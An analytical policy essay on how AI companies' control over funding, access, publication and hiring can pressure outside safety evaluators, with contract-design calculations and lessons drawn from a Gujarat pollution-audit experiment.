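A dispute between two AI companies shows how hard it is to establish motives. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI gave each other special access, with relaxed safety filters, to test each other's models. Soon afterwards, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access over an alleged breach of its terms of use. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, both companies said the decision was unrelated to the tests. That may well be true, but outsiders had only the order of events to judge by.

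### Negotiations over publication

A company that controls publication can keep an evaluator's findings from readers while still giving the evaluator money and access. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control.

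The companies feared that evaluators working inside them would take trade secrets to competitors. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Both would reduce the risk of leaks. But employees might speak less freely to evaluators with a colleague watching, and an evaluator that could work inside only one company at a time would have more to lose by offending it.

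Anthropic told Reuters that the description of it as seeking significant control did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models operate and built a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

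Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI ruled out approval of whole reports but did not say how much it could redact. The sources and the companies may also have been describing different stages of the talks, since one source said that Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms a week later, with three tiers of access for evaluators. Those at the lowest tier carry out only narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those at the second receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions in categories that Anthropic sets in advance. They can publicly contest these redactions, as can METR. The third tier adds employee-like access. METR is the only evaluator at that tier, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with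 METR's team as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic.

Anthropic gives newer partners less access at first, while it checks that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. This is a reasonable precaution against leaks, but the need for secrecy is a reason to redact particular passages and does not by itself justify a veto over a whole report. SecureBio can refuse to publish a misleading version of a report under its own rule against redactions that hide unfavourable results, but at the lowest tier it would still need Anthropic's permission to publish an accurate one.

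### What redactions can remove

A company can leave an evaluator's conclusions intact but remove the evidence for them. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, based on about 11 weeks of work with internal data and staff interviews. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had given Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's account, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

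Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for speeding up, increasing the risks that worried METR (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so the redactions do not look like an attempt to suppress an unwelcome conclusion.

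However, if Anthropic had disagreed with METR, it could have called the estimate unsupported when readers could not see the evidence for it. METR's main protection was its right to disclose that its findings depended on redacted evidence, which it used. The project began before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information in this report, so the case does not test the narrower redaction categories it agreed to for METR's embedded team.

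### Could Anthropic demote an evaluator?

The published accounts of the scheme describe no rule that would stop Anthropic from moving an evaluator to a lower tier after an unwelcome report. Reuters and Clubic describe how evaluators can gain access and publication rights, but neither mentions conditions for taking them away or a right of appeal.

An evaluator moved from the third tier to the second would lose its close view of the company but could still publish freely. A move from the second to the first would be worse, because the evaluator would then need permission to publish. If the new terms applied to work already under way, Anthropic could demote an evaluator after seeing an alarming draft and then block the report. The evaluator might also need Anthropic's permission to publish an account of the demotion.

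A company could also pressure an evaluator less conspicuously, by declining to expand its access or publication rights. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and broader publication rights once the review is finished. SecureBio therefore has an incentive to please Anthropic, much as an evaluator waiting for a contract renewal would, though there is no sign that this has affected its work.

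METR's experience is the best evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism. In a critical review in May 2026, METR wrote that the staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions. Afterward, METR still evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, and received top-tier access.

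However, Anthropic would find it unusually awkward to punish METR, because METR is well known, is Anthropic's only evaluator in the top tier, and has promised to describe the limits of its access in its report. A better test would be a lesser-known evaluator in the lowest tier that criticised Anthropic severely and was then promoted to a higher tier.

### Bak-Coleman's criticism of AEF-1

In December 2026, Bak-Coleman argued that AEF-1 cannot address the use of future access to influence a current evaluation. AEF-1 requires sufficient technical access for the evaluation in progress, but an evaluator completing its checklist can record only what the company has already provided. An evaluator that softened its report to get an invitation to test the next model could still truthfully report that its access this time was excellent.

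Bak-Coleman also objected to the standard's treatment of employment. The checklist asks whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company a month ago, recently finished consulting for it, or is considering a job offer from it can answer no. Scientific journals commonly also ask about the recent past. *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant.

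Bak-Coleman's most striking example is METR's November assessment of Anthropic. He says that one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment. That answer would be accurate, because a job candidate is not yet an employee. He cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks, so METR seems to have told readers more than the question required. Disclosure would let readers judge the conflict, but the evaluator would still have an interest in staying on good terms with Anthropic.

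Bak-Coleman also mentions a former OpenAI employee who joined METR and worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, and a researcher who consulted for OpenAI before co-writing a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Neither case proves bias, and AEF-1's general rule on disclosing conflicts of interest could cover all three. His objection is stronger against the checklist, because people completing a form may disclose only what it asks about.

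A job offer can undermine an evaluator even when its funding is secure, because the offer benefits the person writing the report rather than the organisation. Bak-Coleman imagines a company offering a researcher at an evaluator four times his current salary, plus shares, during an evaluation. The company may simply want a good researcher, since people who evaluate AI systems have the skills that AI companies need. Hiring can also hurt an evaluator after it publishes. If a company recruited the three people at a small evaluator who best understood the company's monitoring systems, the evaluator might be unable to repeat its investigation the following year.

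### Legal threats and friendlier evaluators

Outside researchers risk legal claims that they have infringed copyright, broken a contract or bypassed a company's technical controls, according to NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy. Some commenters proposed a safe harbour, a rule protecting research into AI risks from such claims. Embedded evaluators have permission to work inside a company, but they have signed confidentiality agreements that give it more grounds to sue. Even a weak claim could take up months of a small nonprofit's time and leave it with large legal bills. An evaluator might therefore remove a paragraph from a report if the company only mentions the possibility of suing.

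A company can also keep its critic and add a friendlier evaluator. Even honest disagreement between evaluators would then help the company. If three competent evaluators examine a model's safeguards, and each independently has a 30% chance of finding them adequate, the chance that at least one does is about 66%. The company can quote a favorable evaluator in its announcement. If it also controls publication, as Anthropic does at its lowest tier, it could prevent the others from publishing.

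More evaluators usually help, because a biology specialist may miss a problem that a computer security specialist would notice. But readers need to know how many evaluators the company engaged, and whether it blocked publication of any of their reports.

### What a wider clause would have to cover

A clause covering these kinds of pressure would need several separate promises, each of which a determined company could partly evade.

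| Pressure | Possible contract term | What the company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Less or later access | The same level of access and number of testing days for the next two major models | Describe a major release as a minor update |
| Fewer credits | A fixed number of test attempts, reserved before testing begins | Refuse extra credits when a result needs further checks |
| Control over publication | A closed list of redaction categories, and a right to say which findings depend on redacted evidence | Interpret the categories broadly |
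| Demotion | Written reasons, an outside decision, and unchanged rights for work already under way | Never promote the evaluator |
| Legal threats | No lawsuits over findings that have gone through the agreed confidentiality review | Sue over an alleged leak |
| Job offers | Disclosure of all job talks, and no recruitment from the team until a year after publication | Recruit them when the year ends |
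| Friendlier evaluators | A public list of every evaluator engaged and every unpublished report | Give the most favourable report the most publicity |

The promise of access would need exceptions for security breaches and incompetent work, like those in the non-retaliation clause for funding. It should also explicitly cover the next model, because otherwise an evaluator could have a secure contract but no new model to test. The limit on recruitment should be brief and bind the company rather than the staff, who would otherwise have to limit their own careers to work in evaluation.

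Contracts cannot control how willingly people cooperate. A company that promises 15 interviews still cannot guarantee that employees will volunteer facts the evaluator didn't know to ask about. A contract also cannot stop an evaluator from hoping for a job offer.

Other companies are also free to react as they like. Even if OpenAI signed and kept every promise in the table, Google or Meta could read a damaging report about OpenAI and decide not to invite the evaluators who wrote it, without breaking any agreement.

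## Contract terms that make promised money hard to withdraw

An evaluator that has to prove why a company stopped paying is in a weak position, even with a good non-retaliation clause. Some contract terms can make the evaluator safer, without anyone having to prove a motive, by requiring the company to pay in advance or by leaving it no renewal decision to make.

We can compare them using the earlier example, in which the evaluator earned a surplus of $1.5 million a year from one company. Suppose the company paid $4 million a year, and staff and other costs came to $2.5 million. Under yearly contracts, the evaluator's renewal stake was about $3.6 million, while the expected cost of getting caught softening a report was $2 million. An honest report becomes the better financial choice only if the contract lowers the stake below $2 million.

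### Payment in advance and escrow

Suppose the company pays the fee in four instalments, each at the end of a quarter, and the evaluator reports in mid-September. The company still holds $2 million of that year's fee when it reads the report. If it paid at the start of each quarter it would hold $1 million, and if it paid everything in January it would hold nothing.

Accountants already treat unpaid fees as a threat to independence. *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021), by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, contains the fee rules of the international ethics code for accountants. Under these rules, an audit firm should generally collect overdue fees before it issues its report. If a significant part of its fees stays unpaid for a long time, the firm has to consider whether the debt amounts to a loan and whether to continue as auditor.

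A company that pays in advance gives up its easiest response to late or careless work, which is to withhold payment. A small evaluator might also spend the money and then go out of business. The company could ask for a refund clause, but a broad one would restore the leverage that advance payment removed, so the contract should limit refunds to undelivered work. Even then, advance payment protects only the current fee, and $3.6 million still depends on renewal.

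Escrow gives the company more assurance that the evaluator will deliver its report. The company deposits the money with a neutral third party, such as a bank or law firm, which pays the evaluator on delivery, whatever the report concludes. The release conditions should be facts the third party can check, such as whether the report answers the agreed questions and describes the methods. IESBA forbids auditors to charge contingent fees even indirectly, and gives a fee charged through an intermediary as an example. Releasing escrowed money only after a favourable finding would create the same problem.

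The company can block an escrow payment that requires its signature, and it can delay one that has to wait for publication by prolonging its review of redactions. The escrow agent could instead pay 14 days after the evaluator delivers the full report, unless an independent person named in the contract finds it incomplete. Because the evaluator also needs cash while it works, the company in the example might pay $3.2 million of the yearly fee in advance instalments, which would cover the evaluator's costs, and put the remaining $800,000 in escrow.

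### Early termination and wind-down payments

A company that can end a contract on 30 days' notice can still cut off instalments it has not yet paid. If the contract allowed termination only for listed causes, such as a security breach or failure to deliver, the company would have to keep paying until the contract expired. An evaluator that published bad news at the end of March would still receive $3 million for the rest of the year.

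The company might object that it could end up paying for work it no longer needs, for example if it drops the product under evaluation. The contract could allow the company to stop the work if it pays the rest of the fee.

The company could also leave the contract in force but cut off access to its models, then accuse the evaluator of failing to deliver. The contract should therefore excuse delays that the company causes and require it to keep paying during them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that access agreements state when a company may restrict or revoke access, and that independent mediators settle disputes about access quickly.

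A wind-down payment is a fixed sum that the company pays if it does not renew the contract, whatever its reason. The evaluator can use the money to keep its staff while it looks for other work. But the payment has less effect on the renewal stake than its size suggests. Let S be the payment. The value of holding the contract becomes:

V = m + d p1 V + d(1 − p1)S

The renewal stake is then:

d(p1 − p0)(V − S)

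If the wind-down payment S is $4 million, a full year's fee, the stake falls only from $3.6 million to about $2.6 million. The fall is small because promising the payment also makes the contract more valuable, which offsets nearly half of the payment's effect. S would have to exceed about $6.6 million to bring the stake below $2 million.

The calculation leaves out how the company might react. If leaving would cost it $4 million, the company might renew more often after bad news, and the stake would fall further. It might also keep a poor evaluator to avoid paying. It could refuse to pay unless the departing evaluator promised in writing not to criticise it. To prevent that, the contract should rule out new conditions on payment, and the escrow agent should hold the money from the start.

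### Moving the renewal decision to a board committee

A company could give the renewal decision to a committee of its board instead of to the managers whose product the evaluator tests. One factor IESBA uses to judge the threat from audit fees is whether the people who oversee a company help appoint the auditor and agree on its fee.

Suppose the committee decides independently in half of all cases and follows the managers' wishes in the other half. After an unwelcome conclusion, the evaluator has a 90% chance of renewal in the first half and a 40% chance in the second. Its overall chance is then 65%, and the stake under yearly contracts falls to about $1.8 million. Carcello and Neal's findings on independent audit committees give some reason to expect an improvement.

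Directors have limited time and usually know less about AI testing than managers. If the managers' briefing describes an evaluator as slow and expensive, the committee may decide to drop it without reading its report. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for evaluators to have prompt and unfiltered communication with company boards, which would let the evaluator reply. The committee also needs its own budget, because otherwise the product team can tell it there is no money.

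Some directors may share the managers' motive, because a delayed release can reduce the company's value. A committee is therefore better at restraining an angry manager than at restraining a company whose leaders all want the evaluator gone.

### Why a longer contract can increase the pressure

Under a three-year contract, an evaluator that reports bad news in the first year can count on two more years of income. But the company eventually has to decide whether to renew, and the evaluator then has more to lose.

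Using the same figures as before, three years of surplus are worth this much at the start of the contract:

$1.5 million × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = about $4.1 million

After three years, the evaluator has a 90% chance of another three-year contract if its conclusion was welcome. A dollar received three years from now is worth 0.9³, or about $0.73, today. If V3 is the value of holding a renewable three-year contract at its start, then in millions of dollars:

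V3 = 4.065 + 0.729 × 0.9 × V3

This gives a V3 of about $11.8 million. In the final year, the renewal stake is 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.4) × $11.8 million, or about $5.3 million. The stake is smaller for earlier reports only because the loss is further in the future.

| Contract and year of the report | Renewal stake |
|---|---|
| Yearly contract, any year | $3.6 million |
| Renewable three-year contract, first year | $4.3 million |
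| Renewable three-year contract, second year | $4.8 million |
| Renewable three-year contract, third year | $5.3 million |
| Single three-year term without renewal, any year | None |

Under three-year contracts, an evaluator with welcome conclusions faces the 10% risk of non-renewal once every three years instead of every year. This makes the relationship worth more, so the evaluator has more to lose if it ends.

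These figures assume that one unwelcome report still reduces the chance of renewal by the same amount two years later. If the chance had recovered from 0.4 to 0.7 by then, the stake for a first-year report would be about $1.7 million, and the evaluator would be better off financially reporting honestly.

They also assume that a company is as willing to renew for three years as for one, but a finance department might hesitate to commit $12 million at once. If that hesitation lowered the chance of renewal after a welcome conclusion from 0.9 to 0.73, the final-year stake would be only about $2.6 million. The three-year contract has a larger final-year stake than the yearly one only if that chance is above about 0.8.

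### A single term without renewal

If the contract rules out renewal, no renewal money depends on the evaluator's conclusion. However, the relationship is then worth $4.1 million to the evaluator instead of $11.8 million, and the company has to teach a new evaluator how its internal systems work.

Koivula and Tlaie accept that long partnerships can be efficient, but they propose that evaluators working with a single company should rotate after a set period, as the UK requires of listed companies' auditors. Rotation may also make it riskier for an evaluator to soften its findings, because the next evaluator will study many of the same systems and could notice what its predecessor left out. If rotation raised the chance of exposure from 20% to 40%, the expected cost of getting caught would rise from $2 million to $4 million.

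The ban has to cover later contracts as well as immediate renewal. Suppose the company may rehire the evaluator three years after each term ends. With the same probabilities as before, the stake in the final year is about $2.6 million, which is again enough to make softening profitable.

OpenAI's current assessments have end dates, and thezvi calls them short-term pilots. But ITPro reported that OpenAI plans further embedded engagements after this first phase, so the assessors can still hope to be invited back. A short contract with an informal prospect of more work has much the same effect as a renewable one.

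A company can also offer to buy an evaluator for much more than a contract is worth. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The fees in this example would hardly matter to an evaluator that hoped for such an offer.

### Limits on income from one company

Another approach is to limit how much an evaluator depends on any one company. The international code of ethics for accountants applies a 15% threshold to auditors of public-interest entities, such as listed companies. If one such client provides more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm must consider whether a review by an outside accountant, done before the firm issues its second-year opinion, would reduce the threat to its independence to an acceptable level. If so, the firm must arrange one. Exceeding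 the threshold does not immediately disqualify the auditor.

After five such years the firm must stop auditing that client. It may continue only if there is a compelling public-interest reason, a regulator or professional body agrees, and an outside accountant reviews each later audit before the firm issues its opinion. IRBA's *Summary of Prohibitions in the IESBA Code Applicable to Audits of PIEs* (2024), from South Africa's audit regulator, still listed the fifth-year rule and its exception. For other clients, the code sets a threshold of 30% over five years, and exceeding it can lead to an outside review but does not force the firm to resign. UK practice is more cautious, and guidance from ICAEW, an accountancy body, normally accepts no more than 5% for a listed or public-interest client.

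Few AI evaluators that rely on company fees could stay within 15%, because each would need at least seven clients paying equal amounts. If Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were the only AI companies paying, the four could provide at most 60% of an evaluator's income. An evaluator with the $4 million contract in the example would need a total income of almost $27 million, about twice what METR received in contributions in 2024. The code counts only fees, so a version for AI would also have to specify whether donations count towards the total.

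Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that evaluators could find clients outside the small group of leading developers. An evaluator with four clients, each paying 25% of its revenue, would meet a 30% limit. But one large contract would still exceed the limit, and the leading companies do not all buy the same amount of testing.

AI companies and evaluators could also claim the exception in the accounting code almost every time. One possible reason for letting an auditor stay is a lack of viable alternatives, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, says few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of the most advanced models. Much of the protection would therefore have to come from the outside review.

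In a large firm such as Accenture, a cap based on the whole firm's income can fail to protect the unit under pressure. IESBA addresses a similar problem by having firms also consider how much a single partner or office depends on a client. One of its suggested safeguards is ensuring that the client's fees do not significantly influence the partner's pay.

### Reserves that cover a lost client

A small evaluator that cannot find seven clients can still save enough to survive losing one. Suppose it has a reserve of $2.5 million, enough to keep the team together for a year without the company's fee. If it then finds an equally valuable client, losing the first costs it one year's surplus and one year of staff costs, not the whole future of the contract. The value of having a client becomes, in millions of dollars:

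V = 1.5 + 0.81V + 0.09(0.9V − 2.5)

This makes V about $11.7 million. Losing the client costs the evaluator 0.1V + 2.5, or about $3.7 million, and the renewal stake is 45% of that, about $1.7 million. The evaluator is now better off reporting honestly, even under an ordinary yearly contract.

The result depends heavily on how soon the evaluator finds a new client. If the search took two years, and the evaluator had saved enough to keep its staff throughout, the stake would be about $2.9 million. Few companies buy evaluations, so two years may be more realistic than one, especially for an evaluator known for harsh reports.

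Building the reserve is also difficult. An evaluator that saved its whole surplus of $1.5 million a year would need 20 months to reach $2.5 million, and would be vulnerable until then. SecureBio asks some companies only to cover the costs of its assessments and accepts no funding for others. An evaluator with no surplus has no renewal stake under the formula, but it cannot build a reserve from fees, and its employees may still lose their jobs if a contract ends. Donors could help by funding reserves as well as particular projects.

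### Whether secure money leads to weaker work

An evaluator whose pay doesn't depend on its findings may also be tempted to do less work. Suppose it could save $300,000 a year by running far fewer tests. Under yearly contracts, a company with a 50% chance of noticing could punish the evaluator by not renewing, so the evaluator's expected loss would be about $3.2 million. The company couldn't punish it this way under a single term without renewal.

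However, the chance of renewal encourages careful work only if the company wants careful work. Fewer tests usually find fewer problems, and a company in a hurry to release a model might rehire an evaluator that missed some. A single term without renewal therefore reduces diligence less than the calculation suggests, though an evaluator may still lose interest or send its best people to the next client in the last months of its contract.

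An independent quality review can replace part of the lost incentive. In the example, the escrow agent could hold the final $800,000 of each year's fee until an outside reviewer had checked the work. If the reviewer had a 50% chance of catching the missing tests, the evaluator would expect to lose $400,000 by skipping them, which is more than it would save. The reviewer would judge only whether the evaluator had run the agreed tests and whether the evidence supported the conclusions, not whether the company liked them.

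The Frontier Model Forum describes methods for checking AI companies' own tests, and a reviewer could also use them to check an evaluator's tests. One is to rerun selected tests, usually those with surprising results or results close to a safety threshold. This can reveal errors, but a model may respond differently to the same prompt, so a mismatch does not prove carelessness. Another is to examine whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, which is most useful while the evaluator can still change the design.

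Brundage and colleagues suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, because researchers have found that this improves results in financial auditing. Signing takes almost no effort and makes it harder for a senior evaluator to blame junior staff for a careless report.

If the company chose the reviewer, it could pick someone likely to find fault with a critical report, which would put the $800,000 at risk. A reviewer from another evaluation organisation might be competing for the next contract or hesitate to criticise a friend. The reviewer would also need to see confidential records, which the company could refuse to provide. The contract should name the reviewer before testing begins and stop the company from benefiting if it blocks the review.

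Joint work is a more expensive alternative. When two firms audit a company together and only one exceeds the fee threshold, IESBA lets the other firm's involvement replace an outside review if each does enough work to take full responsibility for the opinion. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter similarly want companies to embed several evaluators and encourage them to explain where their conclusions differ. Two evaluators examining the same risk would probably notice each other's shortcuts, but the company might have to pay almost twice as much.

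### What a small evaluator could request

A small evaluator with one large client could ask for the following combination, using the fees and costs in the example.

| Term | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|
| One three-year term, with no later paid work for the company | Hopes of a job offer, a takeover or future model access |
| $800,000 at the start of each quarter | Claims that the evaluator did not do the work and owes a refund |
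| $800,000 a year in escrow until an outside quality review | A biased reviewer, or a company that obstructs the review |
| Termination only for listed causes, with payment continuing during disputes | A false accusation that the arbitrator believes |
| $1.25 million when the contract ends, whatever the findings | Staff costs after the first six months |
| Permission to save part of the fee as a reserve | The early years, before the reserve is large enough |

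The company would commit $13.25 million over three years and could use the money to influence the evaluator's conclusions only by breaching the contract or inventing a complaint. An evaluator with little bargaining power could concede the final payment first in negotiations. The limit to a single contract period matters most because no other provision removes the company's power over renewal.

If the company insists on a renewable contract, the evaluator should ask for the board committee to decide on renewal and should be wary of a longer term. In the earlier example with the committee, about $1.8 million is at stake under yearly contracts, but about $2.7 million is at stake in the final year of a three-year contract. The evaluator may still prefer three years to make planning and hiring easier, but readers would have more reason to worry about its last report.

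When the single term ends, the evaluator needs another client, and the few potential clients may have read its reports. Suppose harsh criticism reduces its chance of winning a three-year contract elsewhere from 90% to 70%, and the same odds apply at the end of every later contract. The evaluator then has about $2.1 million at stake in its final year, slightly more than the expected cost of getting caught. It faces this pressure even though the company it is evaluating can no longer use fees to reward or punish it.

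## Paying evaluators from pooled, charitable or public money

Even an evaluator with a perfect contract has to worry about who will hire it next. AI companies could remove that worry by giving up the power to decide which evaluators get paid. Anthropic has endorsed pooled or government funding in principle, and donors already pay for METR's work. But under each of these arrangements, whoever controls the money could still withdraw it, and may also dislike unfavorable findings.

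### Who would control a pooled fund

In July 2025 Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund that would select and pay evaluators. The leading AI companies would pay into the fund, and charities could add to it. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The top companies were then spending between $19 billion and $100 billion a year, so each would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie say this is close to what large listed US companies pay for financial audits.

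A formula makes it harder for a company to cut its contribution after a harsh report, although the company could still dispute which spending counts as AI. The formula also makes the fund depend most on the biggest spenders. If four companies spent $100 billion, $80 billion, $50 billion and $19 billion, they would contribute a total of about $125 million, and the largest would supply 40% of it.

An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would approve a list of testing methods and decide which evaluators qualify, considering their security and their record of finding weaknesses in AI systems. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, should convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. This could give the companies early influence, and if they helped write the rules on who qualifies,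 they could exclude a critic before the nonprofit made any decisions. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for reporting interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a US science policy group, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The fees would also help new auditing firms enter the market.

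The proposal responds partly to recent Supreme Court decisions that, its two authors argue, have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. They expect more partisan influence on agencies, so they want government to oversee private auditors instead of doing the testing itself. But the clearinghouse would be open to the same influence. An administration that disliked an auditor might press the clearinghouse to withdraw the auditor's accreditation or give that auditor only minor work.

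### How companies could defund a pool together

A company that leaves a pool reduces funding for every evaluator in it. Suppose four companies each contribute $25 million a year, and one leaves over a harsh report. If the loss is spread evenly, the evaluator that wrote the report loses a quarter of its income from the pool, but so do evaluators that never mentioned the company. Leaving is therefore a clumsy way to punish one critic, and the other members would want to know why the company left.

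The protection is weaker when a finding hurts every member. An evaluator might discover that a safety technique used by all four companies does not work. The members could then decide that the fund had become too expensive, or replace the nonprofit that runs it.

The renewal-stake formula can show how much this matters. Suppose the members normally have a 95% chance of continuing the fund for another year, but only a 70% chance after such a finding. Assume that the evaluator keeps its place for as long as the fund exists. With the earlier surplus of $1.5 million a year and discount factor of 0.9, that place is worth, in millions of dollars:

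V = 1.5/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = about 10.3

Softening the finding protects 0.9 × 0.25 × $10.3 million, or about $2.3 million, of the evaluator's income. The evaluator expects to lose only $2 million from getting caught, so softening pays even though the fund's administrator would never punish it for a harsh finding. The federal clearinghouse might have the same problem, because companies that can opt in to a fee can presumably opt out.

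### Levies that companies have to pay

US law already makes listed companies fund an audit regulator that some of them would rather not have. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit listed companies and can investigate and fine auditors. Under section 109, the board sets a yearly budget, which the SEC approves. Listed companies must then pay a fee in proportion to their market value, whatever they think of the board's work.

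Companies that want to end a levy have to persuade lawmakers or a court, which is slower and more public than leaving a club. If a damaging finding in the example above raised the yearly chance of losing the fund only from 5% to 7%, the evaluator would have less than $200,000 at stake, and honesty would easily be the better financial choice.

The section 109 fee supports the regulator, while each listed company still picks and pays its own auditor. If lawmakers copied this fee for AI and funded only an accrediting body, evaluators would depend on companies as much as they do now. To reduce that dependence, a levy would have to pay for the evaluations themselves.

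It would also remain open to political pressure, since the SEC approves the oversight board's budget and appoints its members. Companies may resist in court too. After a court in Gujarat made pollution audits compulsory, industry representatives sought several extensions and petitioned the court to reconsider, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds research on development programmes.

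### Why it matters who picks the evaluator

California has begun to regulate evaluators without changing who hires them. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator who backed both laws, pointed out that evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess can create a conflict of interest.

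Pooling the money would not remove that conflict if companies still chose their evaluators. Suppose a fund pays every evaluator, but each company picks one from an approved list every year. If the company picks the same evaluator again 90% of the time after a welcome conclusion and 40% of the time after an unwelcome one, the renewal stake is $3.6 million, the same as when the company paid the fee itself.

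If someone else assigns the evaluator and ignores its past conclusions, p1 and p0 in the formula are equal, so the stake is zero however valuable the work is. An administrator who chooses by judgement might still consider those conclusions, and could keep sending the strictest evaluator elsewhere to avoid trouble with the largest contributor. Drawing lots among qualified evaluators would remove that discretion.

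### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists tested a system of this kind on pollution audits in a two-year experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire and pay an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollution in the air and waste water, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

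The old system worked badly even though it already had safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, an audit team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

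The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Each plant under the new rules had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.

Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

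The repeat measurements showed that audits under the old rules were unreliable. Auditors working under those rules reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The auditors' figures clustered just under the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. The table compares the two sets of rules near the end of the second year, with "just under the limit" meaning between 75% and 100% of it.

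| Result | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings that passed in auditors' reports compared with repeat readings, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though some auditors were clearly still adjusting their figures. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same auditor reported higher pollution under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

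About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' research network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

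The experiment cannot show how much pooled payment contributed, because the researchers introduced it together with random assignment, higher pay and repeat checks. They argue that the measures support one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. If plants could choose their auditors, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would help little if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. Non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy also helped in the second year.

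The regulator later extended the reforms. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors to plants at random across the state, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the match. J-PAL writes that plants must pay a fixed cost for the audit. If a plant can't change the price or the auditor, it may matter less who pays.

### Applying the Gujarat rules to AI

An AI fund could help evaluators plan by copying how the experiment assigned audits. The researchers gave each audit firm a number of plants in proportion to its capacity, then drew lots to decide which ones. A firm with staff for ten audits could expect about ten, without knowing in advance which plants it would audit. An AI evaluator assigned work this way could count on a steady amount without having to please any particular company.

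AI evaluation may have too few evaluators for random assignment to work as well as it did in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. If only two organisations can competently test whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon, a company can guess which ones it will get and cultivate both. The company may also have a good reason to refuse an evaluator that has weak security or close ties to a competitor. The fund could require companies to state such objections before the draw and let someone else rule on them.

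Gujarat's regulator also had powers that no AI fund would have by itself. It could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, or cut off its water and electricity. In the year before the experiment, it disconnected about 10% of the plants that later submitted audits. Even so, around 30% of the plants in the study filed no report in a typical year, many of them claiming to be exempt. An AI company in a voluntary pool could decline to admit the evaluator it had drawn.

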